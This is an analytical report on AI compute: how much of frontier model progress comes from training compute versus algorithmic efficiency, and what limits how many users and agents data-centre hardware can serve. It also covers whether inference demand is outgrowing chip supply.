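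These are large numbers, but compute at the top of the table grew by much more, nearly 5,000-fold. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues break down the gain, in log-odds, like this:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
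| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (components rounded) | +2.5 |

On these figures, extra compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. The three researchers conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals.

Compute is less of a barrier below the frontier. In January 2023 the major developers needed $10^{23.1}$ operations to reach a score of 15%, and they later did it with $10^{21.4}$, a 50-fold saving. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this saving. When smaller developers are included, the saving was close to 8,000-fold. So a lab may need enormous amounts of compute to take the lead, but that compute does little to stop others from matching capabilities that were impressive two years earlier.

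### How solid is the 5,000-fold figure?

The direction of this result is probably right for the period, but the 5,000-fold figure is much too high as a measure of how fast the real frontier moved.

The frontier in the data starts too low. It starts with Llama 2, the best model in the data, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, some 25 times as many as Llama 2.

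It also probably ends too high. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and the figure in the data, $10^{27.6}$ or about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations, depends on an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. One way to check it is to ask what a run of that size would cost, using the formula that Denain and Wu apply to other models:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

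At the lowest price in the range ($1.50) and the highest utilisation (35%), the cost is about $4.8 billion. That is almost OpenAI's entire budget for research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve the cost to about $2.4 billion, which is still far more than $500 million. Without that saving, $500 million buys roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations at the same price and utilisation.

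An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also explain the odd −1.3 in the table. Taken literally, that value means that GPT-4.5 was more than 40 times less efficient, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 was relative to other Meta models. It seems more likely that the compute estimate is too high.

Because these estimates are shaky, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose estimates depend on LifeArchitect.ai. Compute remained the largest source of progress among the best models.

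For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors on the developer effects are nearly as large as the effects themselves, so the data don't settle whether these labs' own techniques gave them any advantage. The companies with clear advantages, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, got them largely from small models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of "teacher models" as part of a developer's technique, so a company that trains a small model on a big model's answers looks efficient partly because the big model's compute isn't counted.

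### Anthropic's account of 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems to contradict all this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high.

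If GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2023, a typical Claude model three years later used less than five times as much. An efficiency gain of threefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimates, compounds to 27-fold over the same three years.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than $10^{26}$, and guesses $3 \times 10^{26}$ for an early version of Fable. That would be 15 times GPT-4's compute, still less than 27 times. According to the same thread, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results.

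Much of the progress seems to have come from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before that stage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The pattern is even clearer among OpenAI's models, where GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

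Pre-training is still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Capability scores have accelerated much less. Better methods or much larger training runs could each have produced the faster fall, so the loss curve alone doesn't show which OpenAI relied on.

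### Do the two accounts conflict?

They mostly cover different periods and models. The data from Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the researchers had no figures for the compute these models use while reasoning. Much of reinforcement learning's contribution came after that date and in reasoning models. When the researchers added ten reasoning models to the sample, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

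The estimate also depends on the test. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was 11-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems, rather than 7.5-fold. Kaplan also counts Anthropic's private techniques as algorithmic progress, while the 7.5-fold figure includes only the gains that every developer made.

There is one real conflict, over the data. If public estimates of training compute are too high for the leading labs, then anyone who relies on them will give scale too much credit and the labs' own methods too little. Overstating a lab's compute by a factor of five makes its methods look about five times less efficient than they are. On this point Kaplan is the better witness, since Anthropic knows what its own training runs used. (Anthropic does have a stake in the question. Kaplan was responding to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss, and was arguing that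 loss misses much of what makes a model capable.)

A rival needs less compute to train a model like Claude than most people thought, but it also needs methods that Anthropic has not published.

### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from about twofold to 60-fold, largely because researchers are answering different questions.

The standard historical figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the 22,000-fold total is about ten times too high, because the models with better methods also tended to be bigger. Even with that correction, the yearly gain is about twofold.

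*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year. Its statistical model puts many benchmarks on a common scale, so it can compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for catching up to existing capabilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model. This gives a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain in compute efficiency, including gains from the stages after pre-training.

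One commenter on the post's LessWrong version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result. The commenter argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model that matched them would look like a breakthrough. Without these two models, the commenter expected estimates close to the older ones. In the exchange that followed, dropping two data points lowered the average but not the median, so outliers probably aren't the whole explanation.

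A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 470 days on 10,000 H100s running at 25% of their peak speed. The last column shows how long an imitator would take to match the resulting model one year later, under each estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to match, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | about 156 days |
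| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks on one scale | about 6-fold | about 78 days |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 8 to 29 days |

Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain works out at a little over threefold a year, since the middles of their first and last periods are about 20 months apart. (In their data, though, all of that gain came between the first period and the second, and none between the second and the third. Shared progress may therefore be much less steady than a yearly rate suggests.)

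The catch-up rate measures how soon a follower can afford to match last year's best model. It probably overstates how fast the leaders improve, because they have no better model to learn from. A large stock of chips protects the lead of a lab's current model for a year or two if the low estimates of this rate are right, or for a few months if the high ones are.

### Methods that only pay off at scale

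The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a big one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that this assumption is badly wrong for the most important method of the past decade.

Researchers tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together they came to less than tenfold, and other innovations from the literature contributed less than another tenfold, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

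The team found the missing gain when it varied the size of the models. It compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance, 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level, and about 77 times as efficient at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

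The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. Suppose the old method's loss, measured above a floor that no method can get below, is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's is $bC^{-\beta}$. Setting the two equal gives the factor by which the new method saves compute:

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $C$ drops out and the saving is the same for everyone. If $\beta$ is larger, as it was for the transformer, the saving grows with the size of the run.

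Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text accounts for another factor of 3.7. Everything else combined contributes a factor of less than three. A developer training small models would have seen a total gain of less than 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

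The finding relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, while Llama 2 70B has 70 billion. It is also unclear how much the finding matters for competition today, because every serious lab already uses transformers and the smaller improvements since 2017 helped models of all sizes about equally. Its relevance now depends on whether the labs' newest methods help larger models more, as the transformer appears to, or help all sizes about equally, as the later improvements did.

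Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the first possibility with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each token, might be just 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A small lab that tested the design would see almost no benefit and might drop it. Davidson adds that companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time for this effect to distort the measurements much.

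Developing a new method can take much less compute than benefiting from it. Peter Barnett's 2025 paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Among innovations that needed substantial resources, however, the compute required has doubled every year. This suggests that a lead in compute gives only limited protection against rivals developing new methods, though that protection may be growing.

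### A lead in experiments

Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If more compute gives a lab better models, most of the benefit may come through experiments and other work that outsiders can't see.

This seems even more true in 2026, judging by Anthropic's figures. With Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs between $120 million and $560 million. (A run with a lot of reinforcement learning would cost more, because that stage keeps the chips less busy.) Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money went to serving customers, but if research still took about 60%, as it did in 2025, a final run of $10^{26}$ operations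 would use 2 to 9% of the quarter's research compute.

Kaplan says that algorithms dominate progress and that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because a lab uses the compute it buys to find better methods, and then needs surprisingly little compute for the model it releases.

How much faster does a lab improve if it can run more experiments? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

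$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With these exponents, a lab with ten times its rival's research compute and equally good researchers would improve its methods about 2.8 times as fast, which is a big advantage but far less than tenfold. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli argues that his main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation. That conclusion concerns METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible lab will also buy more compute for them, and once Tadepalli counts that extra compute, AI's share drops below half.

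A lab that runs more experiments than its rivals learns things they don't know, but that knowledge spreads. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens, including publications, rumours, training on a leader's output, and just learning that something is possible. If followers can skip the exploration, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets than of leaders' budgets. That holds for one of the two Chinese labs with public accounts but not clearly for the other, which is too little evidence to settle whether followers can skip this work.

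### What if compute stops growing so fast?

If compute produces better algorithms as well as bigger models, slower growth in compute would slow both algorithmic progress and growth in model size. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025) works out the consequences using METR's measure of the longest tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans.

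In simplified form, let $g_C$ be the growth rate of compute, $g_A$ that of algorithmic efficiency and $g_H$ that of task length. Task length depends on both inputs, and algorithms improve in proportion to the compute that labs put into research:

$$g_H = a\,g_C + b\,g_A, \qquad g_A = k\,g_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_H = (a + bk)\,g_C$$

In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They used OpenAI's projection of its own compute to forecast when AI will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. The resulting date was seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

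This model assumes that AI won't speed up research enough to make up for slower growth in chips. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a reason to doubt that assumption, so seven years looks more like an upper bound than a forecast. Kaplan's figures suggest that it also matters which compute is slowing down. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with modest final runs, but its total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. A shortage that left enough chips for final runs but cut into experiments could still slow progress a lot.

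Mertens and colleagues think frontier progress may slow significantly once it has to rely on better methods. If it does, followers will be chasing a slower-moving frontier, with methods that keep getting cheaper to copy.

### Training compute as a yardstick

All this makes training compute a poor measure of how capable, or how dangerous, a model is. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed safety threshold of $10^{25}$ operations because he says it is about 100 times below what leading models use and would burden small developers. For most of 2026's Claude models, the gap is at most tenfold. A fixed threshold also allows more capable models over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model trained with just under $10^{25}$ operations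 can match one that needed $6 \times 10^{25}$ the year before. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a secret project might need far less hardware than the agreements' designers assumed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that under a limit on pretraining loss instead of compute, labs would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could jump ahead as soon as somebody lifted or broke the limit. Forecasters also can't infer much about next year's models from the size of final runs unless they know how much compute goes into experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, which would help.

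## What determines how many users a data centre can serve?

The number of users a data centre can serve depends on how fast its chips can do arithmetic, how fast they can fetch data from memory and how much data that memory holds. It also depends on what users ask for. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the same chips can generate about 40 times as much text when responding to short prompts as to very long ones, and agents produce a lot of very long prompts.

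### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Language models process text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. Answering a request takes two stages.

In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, keys and values, and stores them in the KV cache. The model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the values to draw information from those tokens. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every token it writes.

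In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and the user's entire KV cache from memory.

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. During prefill, the chips fetch a parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens, so they spend most of the time on arithmetic. During decode for a single user, they have to fetch it again for each token. In the model Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

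Chipmakers have improved arithmetic speed much more than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI works out what this means for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Suppose $B$ users each send an 8,000-token prompt at the same time, and each gets a 1,000-token answer.

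Start with the data that the rack has to move. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second. Reading all the parameters once therefore takes

$$\frac{500 \text{ GB}}{576 \text{ TB/s}} \approx 0.87 \text{ ms}$$

An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 reads of the model's parameters, which take about 869 milliseconds including the single read for prefill. With batching, these reads take no longer for 800 users than for 100, because one read is enough to produce the next token for everybody. Each user also has a separate KV cache of about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds 0.5 milliseconds per user to the total time.

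Now the arithmetic. Each parameter the model uses requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a prompt takes $2 \times 32 \text{ billion} \times 8{,}000$, or about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations. At the rack's peak speed that is 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, brings prefill to about 1 millisecond, and writing the answer takes another 0.5. (The article also gives 0.3 for this last step, which would raise the rack's maximum output by about 15%.)

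The chips can process one user's prompt while they fetch data for another user's answer, a technique called chunked prefill. The two kinds of work overlap, so a full cycle takes only as long as the slower of them:

$$t_{\text{cycle}} = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B) \text{ ms}$$

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919 milliseconds. The rack generates 100,000 tokens in 0.919 seconds, or about 109,000 a second. With 869 users, the arithmetic and data movement each take about 1.3 seconds, and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, so adding users slows the service for everyone without increasing total output per second.

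The last column below shows how this affects costs, assuming $12.5 million per megawatt per year (the middle of Dylan Patel's range) and 2,090 watts per chip.

| Users at once | Cycle | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,088 | $0.55 |
| 300 | 1.02 s | 294,000 | 981 | $0.20 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 | $0.09 |
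| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 | $0.09 |

Real racks are a good deal slower and more expensive per token, but the pattern holds.

### Busy services have lower costs

A rack with 869 users costs about the same to run as a rack with 100, but it produces six times as many tokens. A popular lab can therefore charge less than an unpopular one with the same chips and model. This looks like a way for the biggest companies to protect themselves, since low costs bring in customers, who lower costs further.

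The advantage runs out early, though. In this example, a company with 1,000 full racks pays no less per token than a company with one full rack. (Big buyers may get better prices for chips and power, but that is a separate advantage.)

A customer with little traffic can also benefit from batching by using a service that pools requests from many customers. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) names Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks as providers that use the same advanced serving methods as OpenAI and Anthropic. Pooling works only for requests to the same model, because different models don't share parameters. A provider that offers 50 models may have full batches for the popular ones and nearly empty batches for the rest. Batching therefore mostly disadvantages organisations that run a model privately for a few people and developers whose models hardly anyone uses.

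The speed each user needs also limits batch size. Patel and colleagues compare a rack running large batches to a city bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow, and a rack running small batches to a racing car. In their measurements, at 60 tokens per second for each user, a GB200 in a 72-chip rack produces almost three times as many tokens as a B200, a similar chip that comes in servers of eight. At 130 tokens per second, batches are so small that the big rack has almost no advantage.

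### From theoretical to measured speeds

Services can also get more out of each read of the parameters through speculative decoding. A small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, so one read yields several tokens if several guesses are right. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of decode at a given batch size but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill doesn't get any faster.

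The trick only helps while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, so it helps a half-empty rack more than a full one. In the formula above, making decode's data movement three times as efficient would lower the number of users needed for full output from 869 to about 220, ignoring the extra arithmetic for wrong guesses. This further reduces the big services' advantage.

Epoch AI estimates the rack's theoretical output at 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second, after including speculative decoding and treating attention more realistically. It then checked the theory against InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every result comes from a run on real hardware, and the settings and logs are public. Epoch AI adjusted three numbers to make its predictions fit 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, chips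 achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and communication and scheduling add 5 milliseconds per token.

These corrections reduce the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second. If each user gets 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks people will accept, the rack can generate about 11,000 answers at once. Many more people can share the rack, because at any moment most of them are reading, typing or doing something else.

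The 5-millisecond delay is much longer than the 0.87 milliseconds it takes to read the parameters. The delay does not change with the number of users, so a real rack needs larger batches than the simple formula gives to reach its lowest cost.

The calibration is also an extrapolation, because the fastest Kimi runs in the benchmark used far fewer chips than a full rack. Before the adjustment, Epoch AI's model overestimated speeds fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output.

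### How much the world's chips could write

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks' worth of GB200 chips and 21,000 racks' worth of the newer GB300 chips, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that if these racks ran only Kimi K2.6, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the prompts.

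| Tokens in each prompt | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion | 20 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion | 6 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 64 billion | 500,000 |

With each request producing 1,000 tokens of output, lengthening the prompt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 cuts total output 40-fold. Most of the drop comes from the extra text the model has to read. The prompt is 16 times as long, which alone would cut the number of requests 16-fold. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes mainly from attention. The model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work.

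The racks still process 64 billion tokens a second, input and output combined, with the longest prompts, which is less than a threefold drop from 180 billion with the shortest. Measuring a data centre's capacity in output tokens alone can therefore be misleading, especially if its customers mostly run agents that read a lot and write little.

Long prompts also make batching less effective. One read of the parameters serves every user in a batch, but each user's KV cache has to be read separately. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that memory bandwidth therefore limits attention during decode at any batch size. At 128,000 tokens, a user's cache in Kimi's format is about 4.5 gigabytes. With only about 110 such users, the rack spends as long reading caches as reading the parameters.

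### Why agents use so much capacity

An agent calls the model repeatedly while it works on a task, and each call includes everything that has happened so far, such as the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its tools. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call had 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 tokens of new input, and it produced 214 tokens of output. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports a median context of 68,000 tokens for GitHub Copilot's agent, compared with about 1,000 or fewer for ordinary chat.

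Reprocessing the whole context on every call would waste a lot of compute. *CacheWise* (2026) finds that, without caches that last from one turn to the next, coding agents need about 21 times as much prefill per token of output as chatbots do. Services therefore keep a session's KV cache and process only what is new. In the TraceLab data, 95.7% of input tokens came from a cache.

The biggest weakness in Epoch AI's figure for long prompts is that it treats every request as new. It assumes 128 freshly processed input tokens for each output token, while the totals that Zhu and colleagues report work out at about 12.5. A well-run agent service could therefore produce more than 500 million tokens a second on the same racks.

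Long prompts would greatly reduce the racks' output even if prefill took no time, because the chips would still have to read 4.5 gigabytes of cache for every token they wrote. At 30% of peak bandwidth, a rack could write about 38,000 tokens a second, and all 48,000 racks about 1.8 billion. Speculative decoding might triple that to about 5.4 billion, compared with the 20 billion tokens a second that the racks can write with short prompts.

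Keeping caches also uses up memory. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 million model calls in Microsoft's office products. In Deep Research, an agent that searches a company's documents, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens on the first call to 68,000 by the thirtieth. Microsoft doesn't disclose which models it uses, so the researchers estimated the size of the caches from the layout of an older public model, Llama 2 70B. At the busiest moment, about 11,000 Deep Research sessions were open, and keeping all their caches would have taken 502 terabytes, the entire memory of more than 6,000 H100s, with no room left for the model. These caches would have been idle 94% of the time, while the agent waited for a tool or a person.

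A better-designed model needs much less memory. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, partly because it compresses the keys and values, compared with 328 kilobytes for the layout that Arya and colleagues assumed. At that size, the same sessions would need about 54 terabytes, which would fit in four or five GB200 racks.

Services can also delete idle caches or move them to ordinary computer memory, which is slower but cheaper. Arya and colleagues calculate that deleting a cache after an hour without activity would reduce the memory needed by a factor of 3.6 and raise the share of calls that have to start from scratch only from 4.07% to 4.53%. In one test reported in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), reloading a 32,000-token context from ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds.

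A cache also has to be on the machines that receive the next call. A Deep Research session reused 89% of its context on average when it stayed on the same group of machines, but only 29% when the next call to the same model went to a different group in the same region. A company with a huge fleet has more places to send each call, so it needs better software to keep sessions on the same group. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses happened during pauses, while the developer was reading or typing, and that the misses led to 3.8 times as much prefill as the new text did.

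For agents, the size of a chip's memory can matter more than its speed. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200. Quilici and colleagues ran the large open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on both. The model's parameters take up the same space on either chip, so the extra memory nearly doubled the room for cache, from 22 million tokens on the B200 system to about 43 million on the B300 system. With 384 agent sessions running, the B300s found 91% of the context in their fast memory. The B200s found 73%, even with only 196 sessions, and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

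This makes H100-equivalents, which count only arithmetic, a poor guide to how many agents a data centre can run. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. On that test, Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200, a 41-fold difference, though the GB300's arithmetic is only a few times faster. Nvidia has an interest in selling the newer chip, but the two do differ a lot in how they are connected and how much memory they can pool.

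### Assumptions behind the world estimate

Treating every request as new is only one of the simplifications in Epoch AI's estimate. Several others could change it substantially:

- It assumes that the racks do nothing but serve customers, all day and all night. In practice, many of them do other work, such as research, and traffic rises and falls. This makes the estimate too high.
- It leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI compute, including Google's TPUs and Nvidia's older chips. This makes it too low.
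- It uses Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for models whose size is secret. Judging by prices, Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Larger models would generally mean fewer tokens.
- It stores parameters as 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the chips would have twice as much data to read.
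- It holds software fixed. Patel and colleagues saw the maximum output of GB200 racks rise by 20% in little more than a month, on the same chips.

So 500 million to 20 billion is a rough range for one model on one type of hardware. The comparison between long and short prompts is more reliable than either number, because most of these errors affect both.

### How fast capacity is growing

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It projected that the supply of tokens, for a fixed model and prompt length, would grow at about the slower rate, because arithmetic speed would eventually become the bottleneck.

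More recently, chip sales have been growing more slowly than that, at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. But capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute was doing about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

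With growth of 3.4-fold a year, the racks' output on 128,000-token prompts would take three years to reach their end-of-2025 output on 8,000-token prompts, or four years with growth of 2.5-fold. If customers switch from short chats to long agent sessions, they could use up several years of growth in supply without sending more requests.

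## Is demand for inference growing faster than supply?

Demand for inference is probably growing faster than the capacity to serve it, but perhaps by much less than Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. Epoch put growth in demand at about tenfold a year and growth in supply at 3.4-fold, whereas Google's token counts have grown only four- to fivefold a year since mid-2025. Some labs clearly don't have enough chips, though that doesn't mean there is a global shortage.

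### Counting tokens

Nobody measures demand for inference directly. Companies publish how many tokens they process, usually adding input and output together, and the total excludes requests they turn away.

Google publishes two useful series, the broader of which covers all its products. According to its *Q3 earnings call*, Google was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, up from 980 trillion in July and over 20 times as many as a year earlier. By May 2026 it was processing 1.2 billion a second, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month. These figures include the AI summaries in Google Search, which many people see without asking for them, so the totals are a poor guide to what customers would pay for.

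The other series counts traffic through Google's APIs, which let other companies build its models into their own software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that these APIs handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, over 10 billion in the fourth, and then 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion. The latest figure, about 530 million a second, is slightly more than all of Google's products processed a year earlier. API customers generally pay by the token, so this series is better evidence of demand, though it covers only one supplier.

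The research firm Exponential View estimated global traffic at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, which is four times Google's. A forum post summarising the firm's mid-2026 report, *The State of the AI Economy*, gives over 30 quadrillion a month, more than twice that rate. Tenfold annual growth would explain the difference if the lower estimate is for the first quarter of 2026, but so would a change in what Exponential View counts.

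OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of different models, has the best data on what people use tokens for. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens that went through it. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. a16z's *State of AI* reports that it handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's API alone averaged 8.6 trillion in October. OpenRouter's data also excludes what people do in ChatGPT or the Gemini app, and some of its growth may come from developers switching to it.

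### Tenfold or fourfold?

Converting these figures to a common unit makes the growth rates easier to compare:

| Measure | Tokens per second | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 1.2 billion in May 2026 | about 4-fold a year since July 2025 |
| Google, APIs | 530 million in autumn 2026 | 4.6-fold in a year |
| Exponential View, world | 5 billion, later 12 billion | about 10-fold a year |
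| OpenRouter | 12 million in late 2025 | about 10-fold by mid-2025 |

Epoch AI based its tenfold figure on totals from Google and Exponential View. Google's growth has slowed a lot since the year its total rose 20-fold. API traffic grew 40% in the latest quarter, a rate that would compound to just under fourfold in a year. That is still faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales, but slower than the 4.6-fold growth Epoch AI found in capacity for running agents.

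Google may not be typical. Rijo cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore showing that Gemini's share of American chatbot prompts rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June. If Google is gaining customers from competitors, total demand is growing more slowly than Google's traffic. But if Google is short of chips, its traffic can grow only as fast as it adds capacity, and demand could be growing faster than that.

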